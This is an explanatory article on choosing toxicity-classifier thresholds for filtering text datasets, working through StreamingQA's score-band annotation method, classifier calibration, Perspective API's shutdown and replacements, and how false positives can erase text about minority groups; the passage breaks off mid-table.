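# Setting toxicity thresholds by annotating score bands: removing harmful text from a dataset while keeping minority groups represented

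## What a toxicity threshold does to a dataset

A toxicity threshold is a score at or above which the people building a text dataset delete a text. A program gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles what people have labelled toxic (insults, threats, hatred, obscenity). Builders use a program because nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents that go into training a language model, and even a dataset of a hundred thousand questions is more than a small team will read closely.

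Developers delete toxic text mainly because models learn from whatever is in their training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label three million web pages from three collections commonly used for training, and found that between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages in each were toxic. The team then had six language models continue 10,376 opening passages taken from such pages. The continuations were toxic 26.7% of the time overall, and about 76% of the time when the opening was already toxic. This is decent evidence that models reproduce toxic material, but weaker evidence for filtering, because the team did not train a model on cleaned pages to see how far the figures would fall.

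### From a score to a deletion

The scoring program is a toxicity classifier. Its developers collect many texts, ask people whether each one is toxic, and fit a statistical model to the answers. The model can then score texts that nobody has labelled. Many classifiers give each text a separate score for each category of harm, such as insult, threat or identity attack (an attack on people for their race, religion or the like). Researchers have used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, more than any other classifier. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

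*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of research that relied on the service, explains that a toxicity score does not measure how common toxic text is, how severe it is, or how many readers would object to it. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of similar texts are toxic. Because the score alone does not determine whether a text should be deleted, somebody has to pick a threshold.

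*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) screened passages of fiction with thresholds of 0.2 for explicit content, 0.6 for obscene content and 0.6 for toxic content, and removed any passage that exceeded any of them. A passage with an explicit score of 0.3 would be removed, however low its other scores. A passage with an obscene score of 0.5 would stay if its explicit and toxic scores were low enough. Other dataset builders decide what share of the documents to remove and set the threshold to match. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual language model, removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores.

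### What a threshold gets wrong

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter removes, and a false negative is a toxic text that it keeps. Two fractions summarise how often these happen:

- Precision is the number of toxic texts removed, divided by the number of all texts removed.
- Recall is the number of toxic texts removed, divided by the number of all toxic texts in the dataset.

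Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 texts, of which 300 are toxic and 9,700 harmless. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Toxic texts removed | Harmless texts removed (false positives) | Toxic texts kept (false negatives) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 120 | 30 | 180 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 210 | 210 | 90 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 270 | 810 | 30 | 25% | 90% |

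Lowering the threshold can only add deletions, so recall rises or stays the same, and the amount of deleted harmless text grows too. The number of harmless texts deleted for each toxic one also rises. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes another 90 toxic texts and 180 harmless ones, or two harmless texts for each toxic one. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 removes only 60 more toxic texts but 600 more harmless ones, or ten for each toxic one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what the harmless texts are and who would miss them, which the table doesn't show.

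Precision also depends on how much of the text was toxic to begin with. If only 150 of the 10,000 texts had been toxic, the same classifier at the same threshold of 0.7 would have removed about 105 toxic texts and 213 harmless ones, and precision would have dropped from 50% to 33%. Published precision figures therefore tend to overstate how precise a classifier will be in use. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on 491 web pages that experts had labelled by hand, and measured a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so one in five of the pages it flagged was not toxic, and it missed about half of the toxic pages. But they had chosen those pages to cover every kind of harm, so toxic pages were far more common among them than on the web at large, where the classifier's precision would probably be lower.

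Classifiers can flag many harmless documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored their training documents with a classifier that grades harm from 0 to 5, and treated the 4.7% that scored 3 or higher as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 of the documents that scored 5. It agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. Typical mistakes included internet domain records, source code and safety data sheets. The 61% is only an estimate, since a model did the regrading too, but a safety data sheet is clearly not abuse. False alarms did little harm in their main experiments, where the team added a short comment to each flagged document. A builder who deletes flagged documents would lose a harmless text with each false alarm.

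### Why the losses can fall on one group

The harmless deletions would matter much less if they were random. Losing 210 harmless texts out of 9,700 shrinks the dataset by about 2%, and a slightly smaller dataset with the same mix of people and subjects would serve most purposes just as well.

False positives are unlikely to be random. A classifier learns which words go with the label "toxic", and the names of groups that attract a lot of abuse often appear in abusive comments, so the classifier can treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw found this in its own early tests. According to Hartmann and colleagues, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. They also report that Perspective API too often flags African-American English and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. In those cases, the filter removes text written by members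 of the group as well as text about them.

The invented dataset shows how easily this can go unnoticed. The threshold of 0.7 deletes 210 of the 9,700 harmless texts. If 200 of the harmless texts mention a small minority, and 40 of those are deleted, the filter has removed 20% of the harmless text about the minority and 1.8% of the rest. The minority's share of the harmless text falls from 2.1% to 1.7%. Precision is still 50% and recall is still 70%, so a builder who checks only those two figures will see nothing wrong.

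What has shrunk here is the group's representation, meaning how much text by or about the group a dataset contains, and of what kind. The words "of what kind" are there because a bare count can mislead. A dataset full of slurs against a minority mentions that minority often, and deleting the slurs lowers the count while improving the dataset. So there are two separate harms to keep track of:

- **Hostile text about a group stays in.** These are false negatives. A model that trains on the dataset can learn to repeat the abuse.
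- **Ordinary text about the group goes out.** These are false positives. A model that trains on the dataset learns less about the group, and a test built from it no longer checks whether a model knows anything about them.

Researchers have names for both harms but classify them differently. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for developers, lists "demeaning" and "erasing" social groups as two types of representational harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, use "representational" only for negative portrayals and class underrepresentation as an "allocative" harm. They tested seven filters on web pages and concluded that reducing harmful content also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

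In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) say that something erases a target (a group, a topic, a dialect) when it plays the target down, compared with an alternative that draws on the same knowledge and does less to repeat an unjust pattern. They wrote mainly about the outputs of language systems, but they allow that one could examine the selection of training data in the same way. For a filtered dataset, the natural alternative is the same collection with the abuse removed and the ordinary text kept. Deleting a minority's wedding announcements could well count as erasure if that minority has a history of going unmentioned, but deleting slurs does not, since the alternative would lack them too. They also give an example close to filtering, that of blocklists, which suppress any text containing a listed word and can end up preventing talk about race altogether.

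Lowering the threshold on a classifier's scores leaves in less hostile text but removes more ordinary text. A classifier can also do badly on both at the same threshold. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective API as flagging too much of what marginalised groups say while missing hate against them, especially hate that is implied and contains no offensive word. If "I am a gay man" scores higher than a veiled insult to gay men, any threshold low enough to remove the insult also removes the harmless sentence, so changing the threshold cannot fix the problem.

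### StreamingQA, and why news is hard to filter

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset, built largely at the AI company DeepMind, for testing whether question-answering models keep up as facts change. The paper also describes in some detail how the team set the dataset's toxicity thresholds. Each question has a date, and the answers come from about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020. People wrote about 8,800 of the questions, and a large language model generated the other 137,000 or so, most of which are for training.

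Most of the articles come from reputable outlets, but even these outlets describe murders in detail, quote what the murderer shouted, and print opinions that some readers find hateful. The questions based on these articles contain the same kinds of material. The answers follow the article even when it is wrong, so a false claim about a group can enter the dataset as the correct answer. The language model that generated some of the questions could also add something toxic of its own, though Liška and colleagues note that the article and a pre-selected answer limited what it could write.

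Classifiers have particular trouble with quotation, because a court report that quotes a threat contains the same words as the threat. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) documents how often software misses this distinction in counterspeech, where people refer to hateful language to object to it. Classifiers in the study wrongly labelled some counterspeech hateful, at rates that varied with the identity of the group under discussion.

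Mendu and colleagues had the same problem with web pages. They trained a classifier to separate toxic pages from pages that merely discuss something harmful, and most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88 on sexual content, but only 0.59 and 0.44 on hate and violence, where reporting is common. In two of the three web collections they examined, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumbered pages that promote it by roughly ten to one (2.8% against 0.3% in one, 3.5% against 0.3% in the other). At that ratio, a filter that wrongly removed a tenth of the pages discussing hate or violence would delete about as many harmless pages as there are pages promoting it.

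A question is also much shorter than a web page. For example, "Which mosque did the gunman attack?" mentions a religious minority's place of worship and uses two violent words, and the classifier scores it without the article that would show its purpose. Deleting the question would remove a test of whether a model knows about an attack on Muslims. News about violence against minorities has to name both the minority and the violence, so classifiers' errors about identity and about reporting can affect the same questions.

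Liška and colleagues found false alarms in which harmless questions were flagged for terms including the country name Niger, "shoot", "death", "abuse", "balls" in sports stories, and surnames that sound like insults. They warned that removing too many such questions could itself do harm by reducing the representation of some groups, such as Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. So they had annotators read samples of the questions from the highest scores down, and set a separate threshold for each category at about the point where toxic questions became scarce.

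## Choosing a classifier and defining the categories

Liška and colleagues took the toxicity scores for StreamingQA from Perspective API, which had been running since 2017 and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data, 61 to grade the output of language models, and 50 to measure abuse in online discussion. Most of the others tested the service itself. Researchers who used it as a measuring tool typically kept only the general toxicity score and called a text toxic above a threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold they chose. StreamingQA uses more specific scores and includes their definitions and thresholds.

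### What Perspective API scores

Perspective API scores text for general toxicity and separately for severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity, threat and sexually explicit content. It covers 18 languages.

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Read strictly, this requires a comment to be both rude and off-putting. The people who labelled the training data worked from different wording, which *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traced through Jigsaw's public documents. Their instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave, so rudeness alone was enough. If a football fan calls the referee a bloody idiot in a forum where everybody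 talks like that, the comment is toxic under the instructions but arguably not under the published definition. Neither wording fits a dataset of questions very well, because a question about the news isn't part of a discussion that someone could leave.

At least ten online workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They also marked whether it was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on an identity. Jigsaw derived severe toxicity from the same four-point ratings, so that category is a stricter version of general toxicity. Jigsaw did not document who the workers were, so outsiders can't easily tell where the classifier's biases come from.

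The finished classifier also lacks context, since it receives the text but no information about the writer, the target or the earlier messages. This helps explain its trouble with reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues add that the service scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. The limit hardly matters for a one-sentence question, but a news article's score will reflect only its opening paragraph or two.

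For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short texts to expose weaknesses in the classifier Perspective API. A remark that a woman would look even better with her dress off scored 0.23, while the three researchers rated it 0.85 on average. "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" scored 0.36. Yet the classifier rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. The researchers wrote most of the texts specifically to defeat the classifier, so the results show which kinds of mistake it makes, but not how common they are in ordinary text.

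### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean 80%

Jigsaw describes the score as the probability that a reader would think the text belongs to the category, but it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic texts make up a far smaller share of real collections, which lowers both precision and the proportion of texts at any given score that are toxic.

Suppose the scores were perfectly accurate on that half-and-half dataset. Among texts with a score *s*, toxic ones would then outnumber harmless ones by *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 4 to 1 at a score of 0.8. In a collection where a fraction *p* of all texts is toxic, Bayes' rule changes the odds to

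odds of being toxic = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With 3% of texts toxic, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 × 0.031, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score | Toxic share if half of all texts are toxic | If 3% are toxic | If 1% are toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 37% | 16% |
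| 0.99 | 99% | 75% | 50% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that harmless texts in the new collection get the same spread of scores as harmless texts in Jigsaw's dataset, and likewise for toxic ones. That assumption probably fails for news, since a harmless report of a murder contains more violent words than harmless chat does.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared the classifier's scores with human judgments of tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Five trained annotators read 1,000 tweets drawn evenly from the whole range of scores. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that most of them would call the tweet toxic. The classifier still ranked the tweets well, scoring a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a randomly chosen harmless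 one about 90% of the time. That is good enough for setting a threshold by annotation, because the scores only have to put texts in a sensible order and annotators determine how many are toxic at each level.

### Six categories, adapted for news

Liška and colleagues used the six specific scores because their first annotations indicated that these worked better than the general toxicity score. They gave no figures for the comparison, but the result is plausible. A general score combines swearing and threats, so both must share one threshold. Annotators also have a narrower question to answer when they judge one category at a time.

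Text that is toxic in a way the six categories don't cover may get through, and Jigsaw never specified whether its categories were meant to be exhaustive. The classifier for sexually explicit content was also still experimental in 2021, according to Rieder and Skop, which meant it had been tested less than the others. Jigsaw discouraged developers from using experimental scores in real products.

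For the annotation, the team adapted Jigsaw's definitions as follows.

| Category | What the annotators were to count |
| --- | --- |
| Identity attack | Negative, discriminatory, stereotyping or hateful content about a group, for instance by race, religion, gender, nationality, disability, age or sexual orientation. Also content that needlessly reinforces such a picture of a minority, or whose implication may be negative and whose truth is doubtful |
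| Insult | Inflammatory, insulting or negative language about a person or group, whether or not it concerns their identity |
| Profanity | Swear words, curses and other obscene language |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments, or ones very likely to drive a user out of a discussion. Milder cases, such as friendly swearing, mostly fall outside |
| Sexually explicit | Lewd content, and needlessly graphic or detailed references to sexual acts or body parts |
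| Threat | Threatening language and encouragement of violence or harm, including self-harm. Also needlessly graphic or detailed reporting of a violent incident |

Liška and colleagues call their changes minor, but two of them matter a good deal for news. Under the adapted definition of threat, a question that dwells on a murder victim's injuries can count as a threat even though it threatens nobody, while a question about which weapon the murderer used would normally stay in the dataset. The distinction depends on the word "unnecessarily" in the original wording. A newspaper can't report a murder without describing some violence, so the annotators had to decide how much detail a question needed.

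The change to the identity attack category addresses false or doubtful claims. Suppose an opinion article blames immigrants for most of a town's burglaries. A question based on it might ask which group commits most of the burglaries, with "immigrants" as the correct answer. The question contains no insults and looks innocent by itself. But the question and answer together count as an identity attack under the adapted definition, because they imply something negative about a group that would need fact-checking.

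The clause about needlessly reinforcing a negative picture can also apply to true statements. Under it, a question about a real crime by a member of a minority could be judged either harmful or acceptable. An annotator who reads the clause broadly will remove accurate news about the minority along with hostile portrayals.

The new definitions changed how the annotators judged questions, but Perspective API still scored them as it had been trained to score online comments. It would not necessarily give a high threat score to a gruesome but unthreatening report, and it could not check a claim about burglaries. Because the annotators started from the highest scores, they would rarely have seen such a question unless something else in its wording had raised its score. When they did see one, counting it as toxic raised the toxic share of its score band. That could lower the threshold and remove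 more of the harmless questions with similar scores.

### How retraining moves a threshold

A threshold applies to only one version of a classifier. When developers retrain the model, the same text can get a different score, so the old threshold can remove different texts.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) tested this on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The collection's makers had scored the sentences with Perspective API by 2020, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and split each sentence into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts moved from above 0.5 to below it, and 232 moved the other way. They report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although their counts (21,744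 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

The change was larger among the highest scores, where people usually set thresholds for filtering datasets. Of the 25,000 whole sentences that scored 0.75 or more in 2020, 5,228 still did in 2023. Deleting everything from 0.75 up would have removed nearly five times as many sentences with the 2020 scores as with the 2023 scores.

Much of this was an improvement. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the scores for several prompts containing obscenities rose sharply. But a threshold chosen for the old classifier can be wrong for a better one. If toxic texts that used to score 0.8 now score 0.65, a filter that still removes only texts scoring above 0.75 will keep them.

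Scores also shifted by different amounts in different categories. Pozzobon and colleagues compared the old and new scores using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between the two sets after sorting each from lowest to highest. The distance was 0.189 for threat, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.093 for profanity. StreamingQA's annotators worked in bands 0.05 wide, so the average shift for threat was almost four bands. Each category's threshold would need its own check after an update.

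Retraining a classifier can also change which groups lose text. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first and fifth versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier and reports that the fifth performs more evenly across identity terms, after Jigsaw had worked on the early errors.

Users had little chance of keeping up with these changes, because they could not request an earlier version and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found large changes even in results that other researchers had published only a few months before, with no announcement to explain them. StreamingQA is partly protected because Liška and colleagues released the scores with the questions, so anyone can still apply the published thresholds to those scores. The same thresholds would filter new questions differently if a later version scored them.

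### What can replace Perspective API

Anyone starting a dataset now needs a classifier other than Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering access requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. In its notice, Jigsaw mentions tools that Perspective API inspired but does not name them or announce a successor.

Hartmann and colleagues compare several candidates, mostly on the basis of their documentation. The four main options differ as follows.

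| Option | Versioning | Languages | Categories | Known bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Users can keep a fixed copy | 7 | Based on Jigsaw's labels | Scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent; its developers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | The model behind its "latest" label can change | Users should test each one | 13, set by OpenAI | Little public evidence |
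| Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Users can keep the weights, but must save the prompt too | Vary by model | Users write them into a policy | Risk of poor calibration and a poor cultural fit |
| A classifier trained for one corpus | Under the builder's control | Those in the training sample | The builder's own | Depends on the sample and the annotators |

Detoxify is the closest to Perspective API, which is useful but also a weakness. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's endpoint is free and easy to use, but it has the same problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found, because OpenAI can replace the model without changing its name.

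Guard models are language models that check text against a written policy. Their advantage for a dataset like StreamingQA is that the builder can give the model the same definitions as the annotators. A policy can state that needlessly graphic crime reporting counts as harmful and ordinary crime reporting doesn't, which might remove much of the mismatch with Perspective API's older definitions. It would not make the model a reliable fact-checker. Rewording the policy can also shift the results, as retraining does, so both the policy and the model need version numbers.

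Setting a threshold by score bands requires a graded score, but a guard model may output only "safe" or "unsafe". Somebody who runs the model can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe", but these probabilities may cluster near 0 and 1 and leave the middle bands almost empty. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that detectors built on large language models generalise well but suffer from calibration failures and fit some cultures badly.

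A hosted chatbot used as the judge can also change without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' political ratings over a month. Mistral's answers changed when its chat interface did, and Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. There is no obvious reason to expect toxicity ratings to be steadier than these political ones.

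A builder who trains a classifier on texts from the dataset itself doesn't depend on a supplier, but has to annotate much more text. If 1% of the questions are toxic, a random sample of 10,000 yields about 100 toxic examples, spread over all the categories. A custom model can still struggle with texts that report on hate and violence, as Mendu and colleagues' classifier for web pages did. It also may not work on other kinds of text. Vidgen and colleagues also tested a hate speech classifier trained on tweets that its makers had gathered by keyword. On the election tweets, even its highest scores corresponded to less than a 40% chance of hate.

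A classifier that supports many languages doesn't necessarily work well in each of them. Perspective API covers Hindi, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. One workaround is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. Dan and colleagues say this is sometimes competitive, but translation can add toxicity, hide it or change the meaning, especially in dialect and in text that mixes languages.

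Hartmann and colleagues recommend clearly versioned open-weight models over hosted services, which seems right for publishing a threshold that others can apply. Any new classifier will need new thresholds. *Get more for less* (2024) scored 10,000 texts with both Perspective API and OpenAI's endpoint and found a correlation of 0.60, with some texts scoring high on one and low on the other.

### The archive of old scores

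Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective API and published the scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they obtained scores for about 5.9 million of the 6.2 million texts. The failures were mostly in languages the service does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each entry has a record identifier, the date of the query and six scores: general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

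The archive omits the texts, so users have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer exist. The archive also has no scores for sexually explicit content, so it covers only five of the six categories that StreamingQA used. StreamingQA is not among the 77 datasets.

The archive is most useful as a fixed point of comparison. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective API. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so they can also compare that dataset's 2026 scores with those published in 2020. They cannot use the archive to score new text or to recover model versions that Jigsaw has replaced. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the scores as the standard for new evaluations and prefer human labels where possible. A classifier trained to imitate the archive would also learn Perspective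 API's mistakes about minorities.

A dataset builder might still try to convert an old threshold by finding the score at which a new classifier flags the same share of the archived texts. This would keep the amount of deleted text roughly constant on that mixture of datasets, but the new classifier might delete different texts, and those just above the threshold might not be toxic. The converted threshold is a reasonable place to start reading samples.

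## Annotating score bands and setting each threshold

To set StreamingQA's thresholds, Liška and colleagues divided the scores in each category into narrow score bands. Annotators judged a sample from one band at a time, starting with the highest. A band counted as clean if its toxic share, the fraction of its sample that annotators judged toxic, was below 30%.

### The procedure

For one category, such as insult, the procedure works like this:

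1. Sort the questions by their insult score and cut the range into bands 0.05 wide, starting at the top. Band 1 runs from 1.00 down to 0.95, band 2 from 0.95 down to 0.90, and so on.
2. Draw 50 questions from band 1.
3. Have two annotators judge each question against the definition of an insult, and calculate the toxic share.
4. Call the band clean if its toxic share is below 30%. In a sample of 50, that means at most 14 toxic questions.
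5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next band down, and stop once two successive bands are clean.
6. Delete every question in the bands above those two, and in the upper of the two as well.

If the upper of the two clean bands is band *k*, the threshold is that band's lower edge:

*t* = 1 − 0.05*k*

For example, the threshold is 0.80 when *k* = 4. A question stays in the dataset only if it scores below the threshold in all six categories.

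Step 6 deletes the upper clean band even though it has just passed the test. Liška and colleagues don't explain why. Presumably they wanted a margin of safety, since 50 questions give only a rough estimate of a band's toxic share.

### A worked example

Here are some invented figures for one category.

| Band | Scores | Questions in the band | Toxic in a sample of 50 | Toxic share | Clean? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
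| 1 | 0.95–1.00 | 50 | 41 | 82% | No |
| 2 | 0.90–0.95 | 100 | 30 | 60% | No |
| 3 | 0.85–0.90 | 100 | 13 | 26% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80–0.85 | 150 | 19 | 38% | No |
| 5 | 0.75–0.80 | 200 | 11 | 22% | Yes |
| 6 | 0.70–0.75 | 300 | 7 | 14% | Yes |

Band 3 is clean but band 4 isn't, so the annotators continue. Bands 5 and 6 are both clean, so the annotators stop. Band 5 is the upper of the two, which puts the threshold at 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75. Nobody reads text scoring below 0.70.

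A rule that stopped at the first clean band would have left band 4 in the dataset, with about 57 toxic questions in it. The two-band condition prevents this. The condition makes sense if the toxic share falls fairly steadily as the score falls, because a lone clean band is then probably an accident of sampling. Band 3 would have reached the bar with two more toxic questions in its sample.

But a lone clean band can also reflect a real cluster of harmless questions. If the classifier gives similar scores to all questions that mention Niger, for example, a batch of harmless ones could land in a single band and lower its toxic share. The rule would then delete them along with the dirty bands on either side. The toxic share alone can't distinguish such a cluster from chance, so a builder who finds a lone clean band should check what its harmless questions have in common.

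If the samples are representative, the filter in this example deletes 228 toxic questions and 372 harmless ones, so 62% of its deletions are false positives. Band 5 accounts for 156 of the false positives because it is the largest of the five deleted bands and has the lowest share of toxic questions.

In real data, lower score bands also tend to contain more text. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) studied accounts that had posted at least one comment with a severe toxicity score above 0.9. These accounts had posted 1.7 million comments above 0.9 and roughly 12 million between 0.8 and 0.9. With a distribution like that, the lowest band a filter deletes can easily contain more harmless text than all the bands above it combined.

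### The six published thresholds

Liška and colleagues published only the thresholds. The other columns in this table follow from the rule.

| Category | Threshold | *k* | Last band at or above the bar | The two clean bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe toxicity | 0.55 | 9 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.55–0.60 and 0.50–0.55 |
| Profanity | 0.65 | 7 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.65–0.70 and 0.60–0.65 |
| Identity attack | 0.75 | 5 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.75–0.80 and 0.70–0.75 |
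| Insult | 0.80 | 4 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.80–0.85 and 0.75–0.80 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.85 | 3 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.85–0.90 and 0.80–0.85 |
| Threat | 0.90 | 2 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.90–0.95 and 0.85–0.90 |

The band just above the two clean ones, from *t* + 0.05 to *t* + 0.10, must have been at least 30% toxic, or the annotators would have stopped one band earlier. For threat, this is the top band, so only questions scoring 0.95 or more met that level. The filter also deletes the band from 0.90 to 0.95, although the annotators judged more than 70% of their sample from it not to be threats. In each of the other categories, they also judged more than 70% of their sample from the lowest deleted band to be non-toxic.

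These figures don't give the number of wrongful deletions, because a question that isn't a threat may still be an insult. To count wrongful deletions, someone would have to judge each deleted question in all six categories. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, dealt with a similar problem when testing rules for removing copies of benchmark questions from sixteen collections of maths training problems. One training problem can resemble several benchmark questions, so the reviewers checked all of its suspected matches before counting its removal as a mistake.

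Five of the six thresholds are lower than Perspective API's documentation recommends. According to a copy on the website Modsys, machine learning researchers should filter data at 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. The band readings are a good reason to ignore this advice for severe toxicity, where at least 30% of questions were toxic even in the 0.60 to 0.65 band. But the readings don't address the concern about bias, because they don't show which groups the harmless questions mention. Lowering the identity attack threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 deletes three more bands, and many of the harmless questions in them probably name a group.

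### Why one common threshold would have served badly

The six thresholds average 0.75. If Liška and colleagues had used 0.75 for every category, they would have kept more toxic questions in some categories and deleted more harmless ones in others. They would have kept questions with profanity scores of 0.70 to 0.75 and severe toxicity scores of 0.60 to 0.65, and both of those bands were at least 30% toxic. They would also have deleted one more band for insult, two more for sexually explicit content and three more for threat, although the annotators had found the first of the extra bands clean in each of these categories.

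Moving the common threshold only changes which mistake is more frequent. A threshold of 0.55 would suit severe toxicity but delete seven more bands for threat, while 0.90 would suit threat but leave in bands at or above the bar in four other categories.

Kumar and colleagues found similar differences on Reddit. They compared Perspective API's scores for 16,000 comments with ratings from five people per comment, and counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". At a threshold of 0.9, precision was 0.75 for severe toxicity, 0.62 for identity attack, 0.53 for insult and 0.43 for threat. StreamingQA's thresholds follow the same order, from the lowest for severe toxicity to the highest for threat. This suggests that the differences come at least partly from the classifiers and not just from the news. However, four categories would fall in the same order by chance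 one time in 24. The Reddit raters also judged toxicity in general, so an insult with a high threat score could count as correctly flagged.

The threshold for severe toxicity is probably low because a text must be quite offensive to get even a middling score in that category. On Reddit, a severe toxicity threshold of 0.9 caught only about 1% of the toxic comments, based on Kumar and colleagues' figures.

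Even within one category, the right threshold can depend on where the text comes from. Kumar and colleagues had two expert raters label samples of comments at several severe toxicity thresholds. At 0.8, precision was 0.72 for accounts that had posted at least one comment above 0.9, and 0.29 for all other accounts. The team therefore counted comments above 0.8 as toxic only when the account had also posted a comment above 0.9. Xin found a larger gap between collections of maths problems, where a similarity threshold of 0.95 had a precision of 0.21 on the problems used for calibration and 0.82 on three collections set aside for testing.

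StreamingQA uses the same thresholds for its written and generated questions. Setting separate thresholds would have required about twice as much reading, and it's unclear whether they would have differed. Anyone applying the published thresholds to another dataset should read some samples from it first.

### What a 30% bar implies

A bar expresses a judgment about how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Let *c* be the cost of losing a harmless text and *d* the cost of keeping a toxic one. Take a band of *n* texts with a toxic share of *q*. Deleting the band loses (1 − *q*)*n* harmless texts, at a cost of (1 − *q*)*nc*. Keeping it leaves *qn* toxic texts in the dataset, at a cost of *qnd*. Deleting is the cheaper choice when

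*qd* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/(*c* + *d*).

The bar is therefore *c*/(*c* + *d*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. A bar of 30% means that *d*/*c* = 0.7/0.3, so keeping one toxic text is about as bad as losing 2.3 harmless ones. A bar of 10% would raise the ratio to 9.

A builder who sets the bar at 30% toxic might knowingly delete a band that is mostly harmless. A band that is 35% toxic has almost two harmless texts for each toxic one, but it is over the bar, so the builder accepts losing the harmless texts to remove the toxic ones.

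The formula comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which deals with decisions where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Medical researchers use the same formula to work out how much people mind each mistake. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

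How much harm a false positive does depends on what happens to flagged text. Minder and colleagues added comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them. They kept a low threshold despite many false positives, because each one only added an unneeded comment, while a harmful document that the classifier missed got no comment. In that case *c* is close to zero, so the bar is too. StreamingQA's filter deletes what it flags, so a higher bar makes sense.

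#### The extra band

Applying these penalties to the invented example lets us check the stopping rule. Losing a harmless question carries a penalty of 1, and keeping a toxic one carries a penalty of 2.33. The net gain of a threshold is then 2.33 for each toxic question it removes, minus 1 for each harmless one it removes.

| Threshold | Toxic questions removed | Harmless questions removed | Net gain |
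| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 (keep the first clean band and everything below it) | 101 | 49 | 187 |
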